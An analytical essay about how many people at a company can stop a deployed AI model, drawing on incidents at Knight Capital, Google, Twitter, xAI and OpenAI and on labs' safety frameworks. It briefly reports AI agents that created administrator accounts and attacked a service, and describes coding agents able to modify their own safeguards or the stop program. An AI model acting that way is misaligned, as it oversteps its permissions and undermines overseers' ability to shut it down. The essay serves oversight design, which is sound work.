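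Eight months later, a smaller failure affected Google's own AI models. Google Cloud reports that at 4:37 a.m. Pacific time on 27 February 2026, a configuration change caused problems in a safety filter that all Gemini models share. Customers using any Gemini model through Google's cloud got more errors than usual, mainly in the United States. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes. They rolled back the change and added capacity, and the service had fully recovered 101 minutes after the alert.

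Nobody meant to stop Gemini that morning, but the incident helps identify who could. Anyone who can change a shared filter's settings can disrupt every model that depends on it, even without permission to change the models themselves. Counting only the teams that run a model would leave these people out.

### How much the preparation was worth

| | Knight Capital | GPT-4o | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
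| Warning beforehand | 97 emails that nobody acted on | Testers' doubts | None reported |
| Prepared way to stop | No written procedure | An earlier version | An off switch for the faulty check |
| Time to decide what to withdraw | Not published | About two days after full release | 10 minutes |
| Time until the stop was complete | About 45 minutes | About four days after full release | 40 minutes |
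| Number of people who acted | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Google was the best prepared of the three, but it took almost as long as Knight. If Knight had responded as quickly as Google and its losses had built up evenly, it would still have lost about $400 million. Knight operated on a much smaller scale and could probably have used a ready-made switch faster than Google did. But it lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a good response by people would have been expensive.

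An automatic limit would have helped more. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were collecting, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up buying about $3.5 billion too much of some stocks and selling about $3.15 billion too much of others. At the average rate these positions grew, they would have reached the limit in about one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

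The number of people who need to be within reach therefore depends on how fast the system can do damage. A 40-minute response like Google's would have been fast enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, which took OpenAI's agents many hours. It would be too slow for a model that could do serious harm in seconds, no matter how many qualified engineers were awake.

### What a runbook does

A red button helps only if the engineers on duty, who may not have built it, know that it exists and when to use it. A runbook passes this knowledge from a few experts to whoever is on call. Google, which calls its runbooks playbooks, usually writes an entry for every automatic alert. Each entry explains how serious the alert is, suggests ways to investigate, and lists actions that might limit the harm or fix the fault.

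Google estimates that engineers with a playbook repair faults roughly three times as fast as those who are "winging it". It bases this figure on its experience with ordinary repairs and published no data to support it. The gain is plausibly at least as large in a rare emergency, when engineers are less likely to remember what to do.

One Google team is an example of how quickly such knowledge can spread. Its seven members, four of them new to the company, had three months to take over three services from engineers in another city. The two experienced members wrote a checklist of about two dozen tasks for everyone to practise, including rolling back a bad release, blocking unwanted traffic and moving users away from a group of machines. The team also read and updated the playbooks and acted out recent incidents.

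After two months, three of the members began following the outgoing team's shifts. At three months they took over, with the old team as backup, and the new recruits joined the rota later. Most of Google's reliability teams expect newcomers to need three to nine months. The playbooks were only part of the training, so they don't fully explain the result, but nobody on the team needed years of experience with the services.

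In the invented company of 2,000 people, 24 engineers had the authority and permissions to stop the model, but only 15 had rehearsed the procedure. A good runbook and a day of practice could raise the in-principle count from 15 to 24. This is probably the safest way to increase the number, because it adds no permissions that a dishonest insider could misuse.

### Where runbooks fail

Runbooks go out of date when engineers change a system without updating the instructions. In a fictionalised drill published by Google, an engineer tries to restore a database by following the written steps. One command now needs information that the steps leave out, and the storage set aside for the job is too small because the database has grown since the procedure was written. In a real emergency, the engineer would have discovered both problems while customers waited.

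Longer instructions are harder to keep up to date. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, complains that many playbooks contain too much detail, often because their writers feared leaving something out. On-call engineers then struggle to find the part they need. To keep entries current, Google has on-call engineers update an entry whenever its alert goes off. That works for common alerts, but the entry for shutting down a flagship model might go unused for years.

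Runbooks also cover only faults someone foresaw. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the power to one of Google's data centres in the London region. The building normally had two main supplies, but staff had disconnected one for repairs. The backup generators should have started, but their controller detected voltage on the disconnected supply and did not start them, as if the building still had power. According to Google Cloud, staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked that for the same reason. The batteries ran out before staff could finish switching to a standby supply.

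Google has since rewritten the emergency procedure to include steps for starting the generators and changing the supply by hand before the batteries run out. Staff at the site practise it twice every shift, so they are now well prepared for this fault. Knight had responded similarly to an earlier loss, and the SEC criticised it for making only changes that would prevent that exact problem from recurring. Google went further and checked similar controllers at its other sites.

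A runbook can cover an unforeseen fault if it tells people when to act without requiring them to find the cause first. Knight could have told staff to disconnect the router if its trades passed a certain value and nobody could explain them within two minutes. Writing that rule would not have required knowing that Power Peg could be accidentally revived, as writing instructions for that specific fault would have. OpenAI's 2026 rule about pausing a suspicious run after 30 minutes works the same way.

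### Google's disaster drills

Few people respond well to an emergency without regular hands-on training, according to O'Reilly's *Emergency Response*, another chapter of Google's handbook. Google started its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006 (O'Reilly, *Google DiRT*). Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, describes its early lessons in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). In the annual exercise, which lasted several days and involved hundreds of people, Google deliberately broke live systems and barred key staff, experts and leaders from helping with the repairs.

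A drill that keeps the experts out shows whether a team can recover without a particular engineer. A company could test a model shutdown the same way, by asking whoever is on call to carry out the procedure in a test environment while the people who wrote it stay silent.

One of Google's largest early exercises simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers shut down a data centre and then disconnected the headquarters campus. Teams in other offices had to take over urgent work around the clock. But redirecting the alarms to them required a settings change, and the system for making it was one of the systems the exercise had disabled. As a result, the alarms couldn't easily reach the qualified people who were awake in those offices.

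In the same exercise, Google's system for tracking internal approvals switched successfully to a backup, but everyone who could give the critical approvals, or appoint someone else to give them, was in Mountain View and out of contact. An AI company that needs an executive's consent to stop a model could have the same problem. It should name deputies in advance, at least one of whom works in a different place from the executive.

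In another test, Google asked staff to follow its written plan for emergency communication. Only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. At the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the organisers discovered that the line could hold only 40. During another call, one caller put the conference on hold, so everyone heard hold music.

In a simulated power cut, a data centre needed to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvals from headquarters. The company had an emergency spending procedure, but nobody at the site knew where to find it. An employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. Krishnan concludes that only testing can show whether people will use a written procedure and whether it will work.

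The jump from one person to more than 100 at the second drill is good evidence that practice works, at least for simple tasks. Google also fixed several faults from the earthquake exercise before the next one. But the drills were a limited measure of readiness. The right people were on hand across the company during the event, as they might not be at 4 a.m. on an ordinary Sunday. Teams could also exempt services they already knew would fail, which avoided pointless damage but left those services without a rehearsal.

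Two decades of drills did not prevent the outages of June 2025 and October 2026. After the London power failure, Google said it was expanding its tests of how a whole group of machines recovers from a sudden loss of power. A drill can cover only a few possible failures, and only ones its organisers have thought of.

Drills can do damage too. Google's drills have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. Knight ran a disaster recovery test one weekend in October 2011, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data afterwards. When the market opened on Monday, the desk's software offered prices based on that data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A company might reasonably hesitate to rehearse stopping a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Google limits the risk by monitoring every test from a command centre that can reverse it, and by trying new tests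 in an isolated environment first. Testing in isolation is safer but less realistic, because the settings may differ from those of the live system.

### The harm a sudden stop can do

The London power failure stopped all customers' virtual machines in the affected data centre. Power was back by 8:20 a.m. London time, a little under an hour and a half after the fault, but it took until 1:08 p.m. to get nearly all the virtual machines working again. Storage devices had lost power without shutting down properly and had to recover first. Engineers held back services that would have made this recovery harder, and let traffic return gradually from 11:45 a.m.

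Google's systems and its customers' own software moved the interrupted work to the two neighbouring zones, which ran short of capacity and began returning errors. One Google service was sending new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Engineers build cloud services to work around a failed data centre in this way. If someone cuts the power to stop a model, the software that assigns work may restart the model in another building unless somebody first tells it not to.

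Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. When Knight's router stopped, the company still held unwanted positions worth billions of dollars, and its loss came from them. After stopping the agents' runs in July 2026, OpenAI's staff still had to delete the administrator accounts that the agents had created.

*GCP Outage June 2025* (2025), an analysis by the insurance company Parametrix, found disruption at roughly 16% of the more than 7,000 online service providers the company monitors. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so Google didn't post its first notice for about an hour. Some customers couldn't tell what was wrong because their monitoring also ran on Google's cloud. According to GitLab's *Incident Review*, GitLab, which hosts software projects, tried to contact Google's support before the status page acknowledged the problem. More than an hour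 after the acknowledgement, GitLab was still working through a backlog of automated jobs.

People can also depend on a model emotionally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the safer GPT-5 in August 2025. By October, Altman was promising to let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. A company that expects this reaction has another reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model, even when it has a better replacement.

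Who can use a switch depends partly on what people would lose when it is used. Google advises engineers to make each feature separately switchable, partly so that they don't have to ask product managers whether losing other features is acceptable. It also recommends moving users away from faulty machines where possible, which can take seconds when a rollback would take minutes or more. An on-call engineer can reasonably turn off one quota check without waking anybody. Turning off a model that millions of people rely on would probably need a senior person's consent, unless the company has decided in advance when an engineer may do it alone.

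## Insiders and departures: Twitter in 2017, OpenAI in 2023 and xAI in 2025

A company that lets an on-call engineer stop a model alone is trusting everyone on the rota. A long list of authorised people means somebody can almost always act in an emergency, but it is also more likely to include someone who will act for a bad reason. If the list is short, the company depends on a few people being awake, willing and still employed. Twitter's list was too long in 2017. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave within days. In 2025, someone at xAI made a change by getting around a rule that required a second person's review.

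### Twitter, 2 November 2017

Donald Trump's personal Twitter account went offline shortly before 7 p.m. on a Thursday during his first year as US president. It was back by 7:03 p.m., after 11 minutes, according to BNN. Twitter first blamed "human error". KQED reports that the company later made no mention of a mistake and said a customer support employee had deactivated the account on their last day. *Trump Account Deactivation Raises Twitter Security Questions* (Davis, 2017) adds that the worker was a contractor from another firm.

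According to Fortune (2017), the worker said that an alert arrived near the end of that last day because someone had reported Trump's account for a violation. The worker then started the deactivation.

A former senior employee told Koerner and Warzel, in *A Twitter Employee Shut Down Trump's Account On Their Last Day*, that "a lot" of staff could suspend an account and that fewer, in the hundreds, could deactivate one. Deactivating an account took one click and probably no engineering skill. The estimate comes from one anonymous source. Reuters, in a report carried by the Otago Daily Times, could not establish how many employees had the power, and Twitter declined to give details.

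The former employee also said that Twitter knew staff could abuse these permissions. It had discussed special protection for prominent accounts, described as "2 keys", but never introduced it. Support staff needed the tool to handle thousands of routine complaints, and the same tool worked on the president's account. An AI company would make the same mistake if staff could switch off its flagship model with the permission they use to retire small experimental ones.

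Deactivating an account is a far smaller act than shutting down a model, and colleagues reversed this deactivation within minutes. An insider who can change what a system does is often more dangerous than one who can only switch it off. Reuters warned that an insider might send fake tweets in the president's name, and restoring the account would not have undone the effects of a false announcement.

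### xAI, May 2025

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began telling people on X about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, according to xAI, someone had altered the prompt Grok used on X so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. xAI said it had investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

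xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, admits that this one had circumvented the process. The company promised extra checks so that no employee could alter the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts, and it announced a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

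xAI did not say who was responsible, what happened to them, or how many employees could change the prompt. This was the second such episode in three months. In February, xAI's chief engineer had blamed a former OpenAI employee after Grok blocked claims that Musk and Trump spread misinformation, according to Fortune (2025).

xAI's review process was a form of two-person approval, but one person could evidently get round it. For the purpose of counting, a rule that software does not enforce is only a request. If an engineer can skip the second signature by using a different tool or an old permission, the consent count (the smallest number of people who must agree) is one, whatever the policy requires.

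People who can edit a system prompt can also come close to stopping a model. An instruction to refuse every request would make a chatbot useless to its users, although copies of the model would keep running and business customers who supply their own instructions might notice no change. This could be the quickest step available in an emergency. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt before starting the much slower rollback. xAI's new checks should therefore include an emergency exception, or they will slow down people repairing the chatbot as well as people tampering with it.

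### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board voted 4–0 on Friday 17 November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to later trial testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra (2026). On Monday employees sent the board a letter saying that unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, they would quit and join Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs.

The published counts differ because people kept signing. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* gives about 500 at the outset and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the most complete figure, with 747 of 770 employees (97%) having signed by the end of the day and 23 not. The signatories included the heads of technology, operations, strategy and safety, according to the Sun Journal.

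Customers wanted to know whether ChatGPT would keep working. Wahba's *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (2023) reports that Brad Lightcap, the operations chief, posted that OpenAI's products were "operational and secure" and that its engineering and support teams would keep working around the clock. BusinessToday's *OpenAi In ‘Intense Discussions’ To Unify Company* (2023) reports that Altman wrote that he was committed to "fully providing continuity of operations". These assurances were odd because Lightcap had signed the letter and the board had already fired Altman. Wahba also cites a report that about 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic.

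The next day, Tuesday, ChatGPT and OpenAI's interface for business customers began to suffer a partial outage shortly after 2 p.m. Pacific time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Encourages Staff to Focus on Work Despite Boardroom Chaos* (2023) notes that most employees were not in the office because the company had given them Thanksgiving week off. OpenAI soon posted that it had identified the problem and was applying a fix, so someone was still on duty, but the fault persisted hours later. Nobody has shown that the turmoil caused the outage or slowed the repair. The episode is modest evidence that engineers who have threatened to resign still respond to outages.

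The board reinstated Altman five days after the dismissal, so the mass resignation never happened. Mira Murati, the technology chief, later testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board that fired Altman, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

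If the signatories had left, few on-call teams would have survived. If the 23 people who did not sign were scattered through the company at random, a team of eight, Google's minimum for round-the-clock duty at one site, would have had a 78% chance of losing every member and only about a 2% chance of keeping the two people needed to fill both on-call posts. Even a team of 26 would have had about a 45% chance of losing everyone.

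Microsoft could have filled part of the gap. It supplied OpenAI's cloud computing, so its staff could probably have cut off the machines. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had also said in October 2023 that Microsoft was the only outside company to which it distributed the weights of its unreleased models. But the engineers who knew how ChatGPT worked would have lost their OpenAI accounts when they moved to Microsoft, and OpenAI would have had almost no staff left to use those accounts.

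A company needs a minimum as well as a maximum number of people authorised to stop a model, and it should train replacements before removing the last few. Twitter's experience in 2017 suggests removing sensitive permissions as soon as a person gives notice. But if OpenAI had done this in 2023 to everyone who threatened to leave, it would have lost, in a single day, everyone able to stop a model.

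The dispute also made it unclear who was in charge. Murati became interim chief executive on Friday, and Emmett Shear replaced her on Sunday. On Monday most of the staff rejected the board that had appointed him, and by the middle of that week Altman was back. An engineer who needed the chief executive's approval to stop a model would have had to call a different person depending on the day.

### The arithmetic of approval rules

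A simple model makes it possible to compare long and short lists. If n people are authorised to stop a model, k of them must agree, and each can be reached in time with probability p, then the chance of a stop is

P = the sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i people from n. Each term is the probability that exactly i people are reachable, and the sum covers every case in which i people are enough. The model assumes that everyone reachable agrees to the stop.

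The same formula gives the chance of a wrongful stop if p is instead the chance that an authorised person would misuse the power in, say, a year. The table below uses invented probabilities of 0.5 for being reachable and 0.001 for misuse. The 300 people in the last two rows represent a company like Twitter, where hundreds had access.

| People authorised | Approvals needed | Chance of a stop in an emergency | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
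|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 0.0003% |
| 8 | 1 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 96.5% | 0.003% |
| 24 | 1 | Over 99.99% | 2.4% |
| 24 | 2 | Over 99.99% | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1 | Almost 100% | 26% |
| 300 | 2 | Almost 100% | 3.7% |

With three people, requiring a second approval means the stop fails half the time. With eight, it cuts the risk of a wrongful stop by a factor of nearly 300 and lowers the chance of a successful stop only from 99.6% to 96.5%. Increasing the number of people from 24 to 300 barely raises the chance of a successful stop but makes a wrongful one about ten times as likely. By this measure, Twitter could have removed the permission from most of the people who held it without weakening its ability to act in an emergency.

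The model's weakest assumption is that people are available independently of each other. On a holiday, everyone is harder to reach at once. If p falls to 0.2, a stop that needs any one of eight people still succeeds 83% of the time, but a stop that needs two succeeds only about half the time. An outage can be worse. If it has a 5% chance of locking everybody out during the emergency, the chance of a stop cannot exceed 95%. A mass departure reduces n for every team in the same week.

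Misuse isn't independent either, because the second approver may trust a colleague. Suppose each colleague would approve a dishonest request 10% of the time. Among eight people, the chance of a wrongful stop under two-person approval is then about 0.08%, nearly 30 times the figure in the table. If the insider may ask all seven colleagues in turn until one agrees, the chance rises to 0.4%, half of what it was with no second approval. A well-designed system would show each new approver any earlier refusals.

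### One to stop, two to restart

Given these numbers, a company must choose between missing some emergencies and allowing some sabotage. One way to avoid this is to let any authorised person stop the model alone but require two to agree before it is restarted.

The case for letting one person act alone is that a missed stop can do more harm than a wrongful one. Colleagues can usually reverse a wrongful stop, as Twitter's did in 11 minutes, but nobody can undo the damage a dangerous model does while an engineer looks for a second approval. By a rough calculation from the table, requiring a second approval in a group of eight lowers the chance of a stop in a real emergency by 3.1 percentage points and the yearly chance of a wrongful stop by 0.8 points. If the company expects one real emergency every ten years, the requirement raises the yearly chance of a missed stop by 0.31 points. Letting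 one person act alone is then better if a missed stop would do more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful one. If the company expects one emergency a century, a missed stop would have to do more than about 25 times as much harm.

A model helping someone attack a power grid would easily pass either test. If a chatbot has become rude, it would pass neither, and the company can wait for a second opinion.

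The same reasoning appears in general security guidance. The U.S. standards agency NIST recommends two-person control as a defence against insiders, but tells organisations to consider its risks where public safety requires an immediate response. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI labs, reproduces that advice. Its additions emphasise two-person approval for operations involving the most sensitive models or the keys protecting them, and do not discuss an emergency stop.

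Restarting a model should require a second signature because it is rarely as urgent as shutting one down, and because all the pressure is to restart. Customers are complaining, the company is losing money, and the engineer who switched the model off may be eager to prove it is safe to switch back on. A second person might also know something the first does not, as some OpenAI staff did about the agents' message board when the company restarted its evaluations on 7 July 2026. A second signature would have helped there only if it came from one of those staff, so the rule should probably require one approver from outside the team that wants the model back.

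The clearest objection is that a disgruntled employee or a rival's recruit could sabotage the company by stopping the model at the worst moment, and requiring two people to restart it would prolong the damage. If the culprit is one of eight authorised people and loses access, the other seven can supply two approvers 94% of the time. If only three people were authorised, both of the others must be reachable, which happens 25% of the time. A small company that adopts the rule may therefore need more people who can restart the model than people who can stop it.

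Extortion is harder to dismiss. If any one of several employees can halt a product that earns billions of dollars, criminals have a reason to threaten or bribe them, or to steal one employee's credentials and demand a ransom for leaving the service alone. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown protects employees as well as the service, because coercing one person achieves nothing. The danger also grows with the number of people who can shut the system down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes people who got IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, and such an impostor could end up on an on-call rota.

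The harm to users may be the strongest objection, because it undermines the premise that a wrongful stop does little damage. In 2023 Morgan Stanley's wealth managers used OpenAI's technology for research and Stripe used it against fraud, according to Wahba, and the Sun Journal reported that thousands of startups would have had to find another provider or close. Far more organisations depend on such models now. A hospital or a payments company could suffer irreparable harm in the first half hour of a stop.

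These objections are better reasons to limit what one person can do than to abandon the rule. The company could let an engineer acting alone disable a model's name or pause its computation, both of which others can reverse, but not delete the weights or destroy the encryption keys. Anyone who used this power could automatically lose it until a review, so that a saboteur would get only one attempt. The company could also move its most critical customers to an older model when the current one stops, as Anthropic's customers did by themselves in June 2026. None of this prevents extortion by someone for whom a single outage is enough, and a company that fears extortion more than a runaway model could reasonably keep requiring a second signature.

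### Who can reach the weights

Most security advice for AI companies concerns theft and favors giving fewer people access. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, for a report on protecting model weights. The report defines five security levels, from SL1, which should keep out amateurs, to SL5, which might resist the best-equipped governments.

Defence against insiders begins at SL3. RAND advises companies at that level to require more than one person's approval for sensitive interactions with the weights, keep the weights in centrally managed storage, and authorise fewer people to access them. At SL2, everyone on the relevant development team may have access, and researchers may have made copies that nobody tracks. At SL5, nobody is allowed to approach the weights without supervision.

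RAND's experts disagreed about how far companies should cut the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure without an aggressive cut, "e.g., to the low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't take a side or report how many people have access at any company today.

Google DeepMind doesn't give a figure either. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that training a large model takes many teams and "results in many people with access to the model weights". It proposes giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it, while a dedicated team monitors how they use it. This is sensible protection against theft, but it could delay an emergency stop, because an engineer whose permission had expired would have to request it again during the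 crisis.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab as the basis for a safety analysis. The lab requires several people to approve access to especially sensitive assets and limits how long a powerful account can stay logged in. Its defences are meant to withstand unsophisticated insiders, but its threat model excludes sophisticated ones. If real labs resemble this one, a careful employee with the right permissions might get past the controls.

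RAND's advice is largely compatible with having enough people to stop a model, because access to the weights can be kept separate from access to the controls. A person can stop a model by telling the machines to stop answering, without being able to copy the weights, as a thief must. RAND suggests that staff work with the weights only through restricted software that makes copying difficult, which would let many employees use a model while very few could take it. That software could include a stop command. A company could then have ten people who can read the weights and 24 who can shut the model down. RAND's report covers theft and excludes the protection of a model's availability, so it doesn't recommend how many people should be able to shut a model down.

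The separation also gives the one-to-stop, two-to-restart rule a natural basis. Loading a model onto its machines is an operation on the weights, which under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues needs two approvals. At least one must come from a "custodian", a person with the highest of five grades of internal clearance. Switching off a name in the routing software doesn't involve the weights and could need only one approval. Anyone counting the people who can restart a model would then have to count custodians separately. If a company had only four custodians, each reachable half the time, none would be available about 6% of the time.

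At the highest security level, protecting a model again conflicts with being able to stop it quickly. The SL5 draft, a plan for 2028 or 2029, thanks security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, though that does not commit their companies to it. It would put the most sensitive internal models on a network with no outside connections. Staff could reach that network only from inside a guarded zone, where two authorised people must be present at all times. An on-call engineer at home would have to travel to the site and meet a colleague there before stopping such a model, and could not do so in five minutes. The two-person rule would therefore apply to stopping a model too, even if the company's emergency policy allowed one person to do it. RAND's description of SL5 also puts security far ahead of availability, and would not let engineers plug in an outside device even to fix a critical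 fault.

A company with such a network could keep a crew inside the zone day and night, as power stations do in their control rooms, or install a one-way signal that can stop the machines but carries no data out. The draft discusses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Either option would have to be part of the building's design because, according to the draft, such facilities take years to plan.

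Secrecy can also make a shutdown harder to plan. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study of the know-how behind models, treats dividing up knowledge as the main principle of protection, with each person learning only what their work requires. A complete shutdown procedure is hard to reconcile with that principle because it has to list every place where the model runs, which a thief would want to know. Software can store the list and carry out the shutdown without displaying the locations, so engineers could rehearse the procedure without any one of them learning where all the copies are.

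### The insider who blocks a shutdown

An insider can also do harm by keeping a model running despite an order to shut it down. They might do it for money, out of loyalty to the product, because they believe the order is unlawful, or because a foreign government told them to.

If the list is long enough, one person who simply refuses to help does little to prevent a shutdown. The refusal has the same effect as being unreachable, so one refusal among eight people lowers the chance of a two-person stop from 96.5% to 94%. Among three people, it lowers the chance from 50% to 25%. If one person can act alone, one refusal among eight makes almost no difference.

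OpenAI in 2023 is the best example of how employees could collectively refuse to shut a system down. If the board had ordered a shutdown that Monday, it would have depended on a staff 97% of whom had just demanded its removal. There is no sign the directors considered such an order, and the employees might have obeyed one that came with evidence of danger. But despite its legal authority over the company, the board would have had very little practical control of its machines. At Anthropic in June 2026, where the chief executive had decided to comply, nobody is known to have refused.

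One person can actively obstruct a shutdown if that person administers the permissions. An administrator could remove colleagues from the list of people able to stop a model, or quietly leave a copy off the inventory so that the shutdown misses it. Someone else might set an automatic process to restart whatever engineers stop. Requiring two people for a restart prevents this only if the rule applies to software as well as staff. To prevent the other kinds of obstruction, removing a name from the list or exempting a copy from the stop command should also require two people, though one person may add a name in an emergency.

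A second way to shut the system down, controlled by someone outside the developer, would also help. If a cloud company can halt the machines at the developer's request, an insider who wants to prevent a shutdown has to obstruct people at another company too. The cloud company would need to verify that the request was genuine, since otherwise a saboteur could halt the system with a fake one.

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat, though this version of their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a lab where coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards and are technically capable of trying to modify them. Such an agent might have legitimate permission to edit the program that carries out a stop command. A company that lets AI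 agents review code should therefore require a human to approve any change to that program, and ensure that no copy of a model can provide one of the two signatures needed to restart the model.

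## What the labs' safety frameworks promise about stopping a model

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026. In the frameworks in force in late 2026, companies write at length about who approves a new model but say very little about how they would take one out of use.

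### Withholding a model and withdrawing one

A company that promises to hold a model back until it is safe can keep that promise simply by not releasing the model or not starting the next training run. But withdrawing a model already running takes people, access and preparation, as OpenAI's ten-day search for copies of Internal Model 1 showed.

Most of the commitments are about when to hold a model back. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capabilities needs such safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a model that has reached one of the company's risk thresholds to be released to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable.

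In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Otherwise, it says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

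If worrying evidence appears after a model's release, the companies usually promise to revise a document. For models covered by European law, OpenAI will update its report on a model if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. Google DeepMind may revise its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, and resubmit it for review. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must analyse some newly discovered risks of internal models within 30 days. A reviewer who reads one of these documents might well order a withdrawal, but the deadlines are for writing about the risk, and a company could meet all of them while the model kept running.

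### What the frameworks contain

The first two rows of the table cover risk assessments and releases, the decisions the companies describe. The other rows cover stopping a deployed model. For OpenAI, "not stated" means not stated in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
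| Who decides on releases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who advises or oversees | Internal experts; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards | Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees changes to the framework | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who may halt a deployed model | Not stated | "Response teams" contain incidents | Not stated |
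| Named deputy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time limit for a stop | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of people able to stop a model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic's framework is the most specific about who decides. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, oversees the framework and approves decisions about developing and deploying models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, normally hears about a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks.

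The same two people could presumably order an emergency withdrawal, but Anthropic doesn't say whether both would have to agree. If each were reachable half the time, independently of the other, they could give the order 75% of the time if either could act alone, and 25% of the time if both had to agree. Anthropic could settle this with a sentence in the policy, and add another specifying who acts when neither answers.

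The policy contains one headcount, a promise that Anthropic will share each unredacted risk report with "at least 200" employees. Before July 2026, Anthropic had promised to share the reports with all staff who hold regular clearance, but it decided that some of the material was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. These employees can object if they think the public version is misleading. Reading a report doesn't give them permission to stop a model, so the figure doesn't show how many people could shut down Claude.

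The policy's list of past changes contains a vaguer hint. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to withstand, partly because only a "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of stealing a model. But that phrase concerns access to the weights, and an engineer can switch a model off without that access.

Anthropic's SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is separate from its better-known policy. Anthropic said when announcing it that it covers how the company protects weights and responds to safety incidents, but the announcement doesn't describe the response. Some emergency procedures may therefore appear only in the compliance document.

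OpenAI published its equivalent on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It lists loss of control as one of four kinds of severe risk, and defines loss of control to include being unable to "shut down a model". OpenAI does not explain how it would shut a model down, but refers to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it has not published. Under that plan, staff judge how serious an incident is and notify the right teams, and "response teams" then act to contain it. OpenAI also says it can respond to security incidents at any hour.

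Those teams presumably include people who can stop a model, but "contain" could mean anything from blocking one account to halting all computation. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, announced in August, is much more precise, but it came three months after this document and applies mainly to research.

OpenAI also splits responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for complying with the California law, while OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the European rules, and its directors oversee severe risks in Europe. If those directors decided to stop a model there, they would presumably need engineers at the American company to do it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the engineers would have to obey the directors.

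According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven outside experts grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to overrule the group. That would make a risky release harder, but it would help in an emergency only if the group could also order a stop by itself. If OpenAI instead required the group and the leadership to agree before withdrawing a model, a shutdown would be slower.

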